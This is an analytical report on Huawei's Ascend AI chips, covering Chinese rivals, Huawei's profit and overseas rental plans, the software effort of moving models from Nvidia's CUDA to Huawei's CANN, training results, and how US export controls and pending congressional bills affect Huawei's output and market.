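Huawei accounted for just under half of the cards that Chinese companies shipped in 2025. Its competitors include Cambricon and some potential customers, such as Alibaba, which designs its own Zhenwu chips. In August 2026 Alibaba's cloud division began renting out a supernode built from these chips, for now only to users in China, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*. The same month, the cloud company UCloud started offering accelerators from the chip designer Hygon, according to TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators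 to public cloud* (2026).

Large connected machines no longer set Huawei apart either. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai where Huawei showed its 1,024-chip Atlas 950, almost every big computing company had a supernode. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a cluster there from the server maker Sugon that takes 100,000 cards. Card counts are a poor guide to link speed, where Huawei believes it leads. But buyers who cannot get enough Ascend chips can now choose other Chinese machines, and Huawei's shortage gives its rivals time to improve theirs.

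### The default platform

Chinese developers increasingly run their models on Ascend chips but still train most of them on Nvidia's. The Straits Times names DeepSeek as an example. Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, but according to 快科技, DeepSeek currently plans to use the 160,000 in its reported order only to run models.

Training is the harder market to win because switching is riskier when a failed run can set a developer back weeks. Xu expects much of it to move to 950DT SuperPoDs from 2027 and said test results were good. Until a leading developer trains a flagship model on them, Huawei remains a second platform in China rather than the default. Its software community is also small, with a little over 5,000 monthly active developers by Wang's count.

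### Profit

Matching Nvidia's profits is the most distant of the four goals. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and assumes that a 950DT sells for half the price of a B300. Huawei's chip revenue would then be roughly an eighth of Nvidia's. Its profit would probably be an even smaller fraction, because low yields and scarce memory make each working chip expensive to produce.

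The business could still become very important to Huawei, whose revenue in 2025 was 880.9 billion yuan. Selling 1.5 million chips at China Mobile's price per card would bring in about 240 billion yuan, more than a quarter of that. The actual amount would probably be lower, because the 950PR uses cheaper memory and should cost less. The investment bank Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, according to The Straits Times. Half of that would equal more than a third of Huawei's 2025 revenue.

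Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, which shows that customers will pay much more when chips are scarce. The increase doesn't show how much of the extra money Huawei keeps, but CXMT's high margins suggest that suppliers may take a large share. Xu told journalists that memory and optical-module companies can charge high prices because of severe shortages, not because their products are so good. The same could be said of the 950DT, and its price may fall once supply catches up.

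Guo and Xu disagree somewhat about what limits Huawei. Guo told the graduates that the real constraint is Huawei's own abilities, not the outside environment. Xu said that Huawei's chip designs have no problems but that Chinese manufacturing processes still limit them. Xu's explanation fits better with the fact that customers are asking for more chips than Huawei can deliver.

### Did Huawei shelve its global rollout?

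When a journalist asked whether Huawei planned to bring the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to other countries, Xu replied that Huawei could not even meet demand in China and so had no plans to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". He added that several countries had very strong demand, and that Huawei was running tests and supplying small quantities there. Shilov overstated this four days after the keynote, with a headline that Huawei had shelved its global AI chip rollout and a subheading that AMD and Nvidia no longer had to worry.

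Huawei also does not seem to have announced foreign sales targets or delivery dates that Xu could have withdrawn, so "shelved" may overstate how firm its plans were. It had been promoting its machines abroad, and first showed the Atlas 950 outside China in March 2026, at a trade fair in Barcelona. But the schedule published at that point was for a launch in China, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026).

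In the Chinese version of the interview, Xu said Huawei gives priority to Chinese customers who urgently need computing power. Abroad, it will serve the few customers who cannot buy chips elsewhere or who insist on a second supplier. He conceded that Ascend still trails its competitors and said foreign customers choose it for geopolitical reasons and to avoid depending on one company.

The restriction could last for years. Xu expects the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's somewhat later. If the shortage at home is the only reason for holding back, a full push abroad is unlikely before the end of the decade.

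### Renting Ascend chips to foreign customers

At the same conference, Huawei Cloud's chief executive, Zhou Yuefeng, seemed to promise the opposite when he said that the Ascend 950 cluster service would be fully available to overseas markets on 30 November, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用* (2026).

TechNode confirmed the day after the overseas launch that Huawei had kept to this plan. Huawei says the system can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, and that it generates 20% more tokens than the previous generation. TechNode does not name any foreign customers or say how many chips they can rent. IT Reseller mentions strong demand in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, and speculation that Russia, which cannot buy American AI chips because of sanctions, could also benefit.

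Zhou and Xu can both be right, because renting out a chip is different from exporting it. A foreign customer can use a cluster that stays in China, and Huawei can give the capacity back to Chinese users if foreign demand is weak. According to ServerNews, the 950DT cluster in Shantou serves foreign customers this way, and Huawei built it with several other Chinese companies for about 1 billion yuan. The number of chips involved can also be small, since one cluster of 1,024 is about 0.3% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

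Distance is not much of an obstacle for this kind of service. Light in a fibre would cover the roughly 2,800 kilometres between Shantou and Kuala Lumpur in about 14 milliseconds. Real cables are longer and add some delay, but a user waiting for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice it.

A government that wants to keep its data in its own country needs the hardware itself, but much less has been reported about hardware sales abroad. One journalist asked Xu about reports that Malaysia was considering the 910C for a national AI system. Xu answered with his general rule and confirmed nothing about Malaysia. The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei is exploring the Egyptian market. As of early December 2026, neither country appears to have announced a large installation of 950-series chips. Foreign buyers also have to weigh US warnings that using Ascend chips may break American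 export rules.

Huawei would find the 910C easier to spare for export, since Chinese customers are now asking mainly for the 950 series. But the foreign memory that the 910C depends on is running out. A country that chose the chip for a national system would need to secure spare parts early or plan to expand later with a different chip.

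## Huawei's software and the difficulty of leaving Nvidia's

A company that buys Ascend chips still has to make its models run on them. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), first released in 2018. Moving a model from CUDA to CANN may require changing a few settings or rewriting the parts of the code that determine how fast the model runs.

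### What sits between a model and a chip

Developers usually describe a model as a list of operations on tables of numbers, using a framework such as PyTorch. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program written for one type of chip. A compiler can merge several operations into one kernel, or record a long sequence of operations so that the chip runs it without waiting for new instructions. If the model is spread over many chips, a communication library moves results between them. A serving engine collects users' requests and feeds them to the model in batches.

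| Layer | On Nvidia's chips | On Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, torch_npu |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, CUDA Graph | ACL Graph |
| Kernels | CUDA | Ascend C and CANN's operator library |
| Communication | NCCL | HCCL |
| Serving engine | vLLM | vLLM-Ascend, a separate plug-in |

Moving a model made of standard operations from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's can take little work. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes training a Pangu model with 7 billion weights on eight Ascend 910Bs. The main changes were to switch off PyTorch's compiler, which did not support the chip, to stop splitting matrices across chips, and to change the inputs to one function. This was an easy case because Pangu is Huawei's own model family.

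### Rewriting one kernel

Suppose a kernel adds two long lists of 16-bit numbers. In CUDA, the programmer writes the instructions for a single thread, which fetches one number from each list, adds them and stores the result. The chip runs thousands of these threads at once, and when some are waiting for memory, it switches to others.

An Ascend core typically has one matrix unit and two vector units, according to *ENEC* (2026), and a vector unit works only on data in a local buffer of about 192 kilobytes. To add two lists of numbers, the programmer has to cut them into blocks, copy a block of each into the buffer, add the two blocks, copy the result out and repeat. To keep the unit busy, the next blocks should arrive while it is working on the current ones. The buffer then has to hold two sets of three blocks (two inputs and one output), so a block can contain at most 16,384 numbers.

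The Ascend programmer also writes a second program, which runs on the server's CPU and decides the block size and how to divide the work among the cores. The best block size depends on the shape of the model's matrices, so, as *CANN Bench* (2026) points out, each new model family requires more of this programming. PyTorch's tools build a CUDA kernel automatically, but *MultiKernelBench* (2025) found no equivalent for Ascend C.

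Huawei has narrowed the difference from CUDA with the 950 generation, which adds support for the thread-based style that CUDA programmers know, according to its April 2026 slides, *AI Full Stack Redefined*. That should make simple kernels easier to move, but kernels that need to run fast will probably still need tuning for the chip's own buffers and matrix units.

### Why better software makes the same chip faster

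*SLAI T-Rex*, by the Shenzhen team that nearly tripled its training speed on the 910C without changing the hardware, gives a detailed profile of where the time went. The slowest kernel calculates weight adjustments for DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only selected parts of the text. This kernel took 17% of the computing time, but the chip's arithmetic circuits were active for less than a tenth of that. The chip spent the rest locating and moving data.

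Tiny kernels took up much of the remaining time. One training step involved 206,503 kernel launches on the chips the team profiled, and 40,063 of them only converted numbers from one format to another. When three small operations run in sequence as separate kernels, each reads its input from main memory and writes its output back, for a total of six memory transfers. A single fused kernel keeps the intermediate results in the local buffer and needs only two. When memory is the bottleneck, the fused version can be up to three times as fast while doing the same arithmetic.

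The team used an AI agent to rewrite some of the kernels. The slow attention kernel then ran up to 1.24 times as fast, and 14 other operations ran 2.06 times as fast on average and 11.9 times as fast at best. Fusing small kernels saved more time.

DeepSeek had already done similar work for Nvidia's chips. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains that the model would have required hundreds of small PyTorch operations, most of which DeepSeek replaced with fused kernels written in the programming language TileLang. DeepSeek also wrote a kernel that sends tokens between experts while it calculates. In tests on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this kernel as with strong unfused versions. At the time, DeepSeek released only the CUDA code.

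According to the same report, this method needs 1 gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 TFLOPS of arithmetic. A 950 running at its full 1 PFLOPS would need about 163 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what Huawei advertises in each direction. For this kind of model, a kernel that overlaps arithmetic and data transfer well can therefore help more than a faster link.

### Moving a whole model

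*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) gives the best public account of a difficult move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910s, one to grade other models' answers and the other to answer questions about images. Getting both to work took twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend's source code.

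Some faults appeared only after the system seemed to be running. The plug-in reserved memory for sparse attention only if the model was labelled as text-only, so the image version started normally and crashed on its first real request. Another fault merged several streams of numbers whenever the computation passed from one group of chips to the next, silently corrupting the answers.

Yu also had to turn off several features that would have made the system faster. Under sustained load, kernels sometimes accessed memory addresses that did not exist, which crashed the process, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests. With six streams, each ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

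Both systems eventually gave correct results, and the image model matched or beat its scores on the original software. The study covers one server and one version line of the plug-in, and it deliberately used features that are hard to support. Newer releases have probably fixed some of the faults. The study is still strong evidence that engineers' time can cost more than the chips, particularly for a small team, whereas a company like DeepSeek can spread that cost over a huge number of users.

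### Huawei's four figures

According to DoNews, Wang said in September 2026 that Ascend's software had passed a turning point. As evidence, Wang said that the CANN community had more than 5,200 monthly active developers, that 61% of CANN developers came from outside Huawei, that developers had trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend, and that users could install Ascend support directly from PyTorch's website.

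The 5,200 developers are evidence of a working community, but Wang did not say what counts as active, so someone who reports a bug may count the same as someone who writes a kernel. In the same speech he credited Kunpeng, Huawei's line of general-purpose processors, with more than 4.16 million developers, so the company clearly counts developers in very different ways. Neither figure can be compared with Nvidia's without a common definition.

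If the 61% applies to the same group, about 2,000 of the active developers work at Huawei and 3,200 work elsewhere. Wang said outsiders were in the majority for the first time, which is progress for a platform that began inside one company. But the figure doesn't measure how much each group contributes. Huawei recruits students through university courses and online contests, according to 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026), and its own staff may still write most of the difficult code.

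The count of 40 models shows that training on Ascend is no longer a rare experiment. It doesn't show how large the models are, and the published account of the speech doesn't list them. A headline in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) mentions one likely candidate, BitCPM-CANN, a model for phones and other small devices with weights of only 1.58 bits. If the count includes such models, it is very weak evidence about whether a leading laboratory could train its flagship on Ascend.

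Developers can install Ascend support from PyTorch's site, which Wang said had not offered a Chinese platform before. This makes it easier to get started, especially with models built from standard operations. Developers still need Ascend versions of any kernels they wrote in CUDA, and a successful installation would not have prevented any of the faults Yu found.

### What Huawei promised to open

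At the 2025 conference, Zhang Dixuan, who ran Huawei's Ascend business, gave dates for opening most of CANN to outside developers. The table compares these promises, recorded in Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), with the April 2026 slides, Wang's keynote and an October 2026 talk by CANN's general manager, Shao Lixin.

| Promised in September 2025 | Position in Huawei's 2026 accounts |
|---|---|
| A technical steering committee | Working, with project committees and special interest groups |
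| All CANN operators open by the end of September 2025 | CANN described as a regular open-source community, with no list of operators |
| Ascend C, the GE compiler, special-purpose libraries and the MindIE inference software open in December 2025 | CANN and the "Mind series" described as "open source and open access" |
| Shared-memory software for SuperPoDs open by the end of September 2025 | Not mentioned |
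| 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power and 30,000 development boards a year | Free online development environment, no totals given |

Huawei has opened a lot of its software, but these accounts don't show whether it released every component on time. The phrase "open source and open access" is also ambiguous, because open source means that outsiders can change and redistribute the code, while open access may mean only that they can use it. A developer who wants to modify MindIE, for example, would have to check its licence.

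If Huawei meant 16-bit speed, the promised 1,500 PFLOPS equals the computing power of about 1,900 of its 910C chips, shared among all outside developers. That is plenty for testing kernels but not enough to train a leading model.

DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, published the most useful release of 2026 on 30 September. It included an Ascend version of TileLang and libraries for matrix multiplication, sparse attention and communication between chips. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) reports that each matches a component DeepSeek had earlier released for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek says that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that the components come close to the hardware's limits in several important tests. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also worked with Huawei on a system of 128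 Ascend 950s.

This removes much of the rewriting for anyone who uses DeepSeek's models, but it does not mean DeepSeek has trained any of them on Ascend. A training run across thousands of chips can fail even if each operator runs well in tests.

### Training on Ascend

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Neither company appears to have published a technical account. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that Huawei's CANN software is immature, which is plausible, but faulty chips or unreliable links between them could also have stopped the run.

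Huawei has had more success with its own models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a large mixture-of-experts model that was trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips and performed comparably to DeepSeek's R1. The training run used 30% of the chips' peak speed, a measure known as MFU. Before training, Huawei's engineers ran simulations to find a model design that suited the hardware. A laboratory whose design was developed on Nvidia's chips has less freedom to do this, which may partly explain why Huawei succeeded where DeepSeek did not.

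The Shenzhen team reached a higher MFU, 34%, with a model that Huawei did not design. But the team further trained a finished DeepSeek model, using 10,000 examples in the last stage. The result is good evidence that Ascend can train a very large model efficiently, but weaker evidence that thousands of chips can keep running for the weeks or months it takes to train one from scratch.

These percentages are not precise enough to rank the two companies' software. The 21% that *Beam Model Technical Report* gives for Nvidia's B300 leaves out the core attention calculation, which was about 2% of that model's arithmetic. In a small Ascend model in *ForgeTrain* (2026), the same calculation is 26.5% of the arithmetic. Excluding it from that model's count would lower an MFU of 30% to 22% without changing the speed. The B300's much higher peak speed also makes a high percentage harder to reach.

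The record is stronger for inference, which means running trained models. DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C and MiniMax's M4 on the 950DT both generated well over a thousand tokens per second per chip. Failures also disrupt inference less, because an operator can restart one failed server while the others keep running.

### Will scarcity improve CANN?

Epoch AI sets out an argument that CANN could become competitive because Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. It runs roughly as follows:

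1. Much of Nvidia's software lead comes from leading AI companies, which push its chips hard and expose their weaknesses.
2. Chinese laboratories have too little computing power, so they have a strong reason to get more out of each chip.
3. Export controls push more of their work onto Ascend.
4. That work exposes weaknesses in CANN, and the laboratories share what they learn with Huawei.
5. Huawei improves its software and its next chips, which helps the laboratories build better models and learn more.

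DeepSeek's September release is good evidence for the fourth step. DeepSeek supplied code that Huawei would otherwise have had to write, and it knew better than Huawei which operations its models needed. The fifth step is mostly untested, because designing a chip takes years and Huawei had fixed the main specifications of the 960 before this collaboration became public.

The third step of the argument is the weakest. Epoch AI itself notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. If they use those chips for training and Ascend for inference, Huawei learns a lot about inference and much less about training, where it most needs help. This makes the improvement slower and uneven, but it doesn't defeat the argument as long as Nvidia's chips stay scarce in China.

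Chinese companies are also dividing their effort among separate software platforms, and improvements to one do not automatically carry over to the others. According to *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (Cao, 2026), Alibaba's chip unit T-Head open-sourced the software for its Zhenwu chips in July 2026, following similar moves by Huawei and the chip designer Moore Threads.

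AI coding tools may reduce the work of switching from Nvidia's software more quickly than any of this. At the start of 2026, *AscendCraft* (Ge, 2026) found that language models asked to write Ascend C directly very rarely produced correct kernels, partly because they had seen so few public examples. When the models used a simpler intermediate language, 46% of the generated kernels matched or beat the speed of PyTorch's standard execution. By September, *ForgeTrain* described whole training systems for Ascend that AI had built. The kernels that Huawei and DeepSeek publish give later models more examples to learn from.

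If switching between chips became easier, developers would depend less on Nvidia, but they would not come to depend on Huawei in the same way. TileLang began on Nvidia's chips, and DeepSeek hopes that its Ascend version will serve as an example for other AI chips. A laboratory that writes its kernels in TileLang can more easily leave CUDA, and later CANN.

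## What the roadmap shows about US export controls

Some US export rules limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make by cutting it off from foreign factories, machines and memory. Others send customers to Huawei by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China. People who say the controls work usually point to the limit on production, while those who call them a failure usually point to the customers Huawei gains.

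### The rules and the production steps they affect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

| Date | Rule | How it works | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send Huawei American goods, software or technology | Design software, American parts |
| May and August 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Extends the licence requirement to foreign goods made with American technology | Logic dies from TSMC |
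| October 2022, tightened in October 2023 | Chip and equipment controls | Require licences for fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines | SMIC's machines, and Nvidia's sales to Huawei's potential customers |
| December 2024 | HBM controls | Require a licence to send high-bandwidth memory to China | Memory for the 910C and 950DT |
| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence rule | Factories must presume that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is a restricted AI chip | Dies ordered through other companies |
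| May 2025 | Guidance on Chinese AI chips | Warns that buying or using Ascend chips may break US law | Foreign customers |

Of the US export controls, the foreign direct product rule reaches furthest. American export law would not normally apply to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, but TSMC's factories use American machines, and the rule treats whatever those machines produce as a product of American technology. TSMC therefore needed a US licence to make Huawei's chips, and it stopped supplying the company in September 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted HBM through the same mechanism, so the restriction covers Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea as well as Micron in the United States.

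Enforcement has been patchy. Despite the 2020 rule, Huawei obtained about 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, and BIS responded with the foundry rule of January 2025. A factory can overcome that rule's presumption in several ways, which BIS narrowed in November 2026, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The equipment controls work more slowly. China has never been able to buy EUV lithography machines, because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence since 2019. The US rules of 7 October 2022 restricted many other kinds of machine, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later. SMIC kept the older machines it already owned, which is why it can make the 950's dies.

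BIS measures finished chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 runs at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since the 2023 revision, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China.

The guidance of 13 May 2025 applies this threshold to Huawei's own chips. It lists the 910B, 910C and 910D, on the grounds that Huawei probably had them designed with American software or made with American machines, without the necessary licence. Anyone who knowingly buys, uses or services such a chip may be breaking US law, even outside the United States. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated the controls, then softened this to a warning about the risk of a violation.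 The guidance predates the 950, but the same reasoning would apply to that chip.

BIS also issued a rule in September 2025 that would automatically extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which could affect the chip factories linked to Huawei. BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), when it was due back in force unless BIS extended the suspension.

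### What Nvidia may sell and what Beijing lets in

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still reviews applications to sell Nvidia's current chips, Blackwell and Rubin, to China under a presumption of denial. On 15 January 2026, BIS moved the older H200 to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new Nvidia chip designed to fit just under the limits would not qualify.

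The other conditions protect American buyers and are meant to keep the chips from military users. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from better chips for American customers. Total shipments of the model to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The testing takes place in the United States, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

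*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved Nvidia chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

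Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports. In August, it began letting in small batches for ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland. They could be kept in Hong Kong, since US rules count it as part of China. Reuters reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on that scale.

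The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, half of what Epoch AI assumes for the newer B300, that would pay for only 120,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted the rest as sold to China yet, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Under the 50% condition, 600,000 chips for China would also require Nvidia to have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

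On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the decision as Nvidia's own retreat from a political fight. But Beijing was refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia may also have had little left to ship. As of December 2026, US rules still allow H200 sales to approved Chinese buyers, but Nvidia is not making any.

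Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the main alternative, which had remained open to Chinese developers: renting Nvidia chips in a data centre that somebody else owned. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2023. BIS reminded exporters of this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The new rule is meant to stop companies from using rented chips to get around the limits on physical shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

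An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, or roughly 220 B300s by their FP4 speed. Data centres that already provide more have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers.

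### The bills before Congress

Three bills would write parts of this policy into law or extend it. Their supporters want to attach them to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their main terms.

| Bill | Main effect | Effect on Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences | Keeps its strongest competitor out |
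| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | Makes smuggled Nvidia chips scarcer |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines and gives allies 150 days to align their rules | Limits SMIC, and possibly CXMT |

The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first, since BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips. It would mainly stop a president from relaxing that policy. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three measures, which Faisal reports was the last approval they needed.

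The MATCH Act is the export-control measure that matters most to Ascend, and also the most likely to be delayed. Senator Ruben Gallego says it is too broad and needs amending, which could delay it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it, because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, earns about a fifth of its revenue in China. Negotiators have already softened the bill, which would now require a US licence for servicing restricted machines in China instead of banning the work outright.

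As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills adds a control on memory. Restricting chipmaking machines could still slow CXMT, whose HBM supply limits how many 950DTs Huawei can make.

### Did the controls backfire?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made this argument for years. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the energy and the government support to develop faster. It has three premises:

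1. The controls keep Nvidia out of China and leave Huawei a protected market.
2. Without them, Huawei and the Chinese government would have put less effort into AI chips.
3. What Huawei gained this way outweighs what it lost.

Nvidia has a financial interest in the conclusion. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects the November rule alone to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.

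Huawei has a protected market in China, and Beijing now supplies much of the protection. Nvidia still shipped more than half of the AI cards sold there in 2025, three years after the chip controls began. Since January 2026, Washington has been willing to license the H200, which has twice the 950DT's FP8 speed, but Beijing has kept most H200s out. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If Washington dropped its conditions on the H200, Huawei would probably keep most of its protection.

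The evidence is mixed on whether the controls made Huawei work harder on AI chips. Huawei released its first Ascend chip in 2018, before any of these rules, so they were not why it started. The controls do seem to have brought it customers. For example, ByteDance's large planned purchases for 2026 followed the interruption of H20 supplies. Xu also presents self-sufficiency as a response to foreign pressure. According to LiveNews.co.nz, he told journalists in September that Chinese people would not accept a future in which others decide what they can buy, and that Chinese chips may be less advanced but "at least their supply is assured". Huawei also benefits from this message, which encourages customers to value secure supply over speed.

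The claim that Huawei gained more than it lost is the weakest part of the argument. Without the controls, Huawei could order much denser dies from TSMC and buy HBM from the Korean market leaders. Instead it relies on SMIC, which is probably why the 950PR has smaller dies than the 910C and is slower at 16-bit calculations. Extra customers do not make up for these losses while Huawei cannot supply its existing ones.

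Over a longer period, the balance could change. The controls guarantee Chinese makers of memory and chipmaking machines a large customer that cannot easily buy abroad, and the state has a strong reason to keep funding them despite their mistakes. If China has a complete supply chain in the 2030s, the controls may well have hastened it. But Xu says only that full self-sufficiency will come "sooner or later", and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will arrive before 2030.

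The argument is therefore much stronger against the chip controls than against the controls on machines, memory and foundries. China's behaviour fits this distinction. Although Beijing denounced all three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026), it is turning away Nvidia's chips, while Chinese factories keep buying ASML's machines.

### Do the controls cap Huawei's output?

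Epoch AI, which does not sell chips, makes the fullest case that US export controls are holding Huawei back. It concludes that the controls limit both the speed of Huawei's chips and the number it can make, and that Huawei's roadmap will not close the gap with Nvidia this decade. Kessler reaches a similar conclusion, but he is judging his own agency's work, and his 2025 estimate of Huawei's output was probably far too low.

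The argument starts from the claim that Huawei is short of the things the rules restrict. That claim is well supported for 2026, when HBM is the most likely limit on production.

Purchases just before the HBM deadline suggest that Huawei would make many more chips without the export controls. Samsung supplied 7 million stacks in the last month before the deadline, enough for 875,000 910Cs, which is more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. Buyers were stockpiling, so the figure doesn't reflect normal monthly demand, but it shows how quickly foreign suppliers could have filled Huawei's orders.

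The argument also depends on China being slow to replace what it can't buy. The controls on memory look likely to delay China by a few years, since CXMT's HBM output could more than triple between the end of 2026 and 2028. Lithography should take much longer to replace, and the controls on it could hold for the rest of the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips in 2028 to reach the equivalent of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre by stacking two layers of logic, compared with 137 million for the best process available for Ascend. That would double Nvidia's current density advantage to almost four times.

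Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan, quoted by The Straits Times, thinks the effective gap is narrowing because Huawei combines several dies, large racks, optical links and better software. These methods make each machine faster, but most use more silicon or more chips per machine, and they don't relieve a shortage of memory.

US export controls have made growth in Huawei's chip production slower and more expensive, but they have not capped it. Production should still nearly double this year, helped by stockpiled and smuggled memory and by the cheaper memory in the 950PR, which the rules do not block.

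Most American politicians want to limit Chinese AI, which is not the same as limiting Huawei's output. In the Senate hearing of 3 December, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told him that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell systems, but it does not say what the signs are, so "every" deserves some caution.

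If much of that is true, the production controls can succeed while the wider policy fails. The November rule is meant to close that gap, but it also helps Huawei, because a developer that loses its rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia has to find computing power elsewhere, and Ascend is the most obvious Chinese source.

### Would selling Nvidia's chips hold Huawei back?

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been blunter about the strategy on CNBC in July 2025, saying the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to American technology. Nvidia also earned revenue from the arrangement, and the US government collected its 25% tariff. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of putting profit ahead of national security.

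The argument is that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips and will buy them if they can, and that every Nvidia chip they buy replaces an Ascend chip. Huawei would then earn less, have less to spend on the next generation, and fall further behind.

Chinese companies do prefer Nvidia's chips, and the leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on them. But Beijing makes the final decision, and it has refused most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license.

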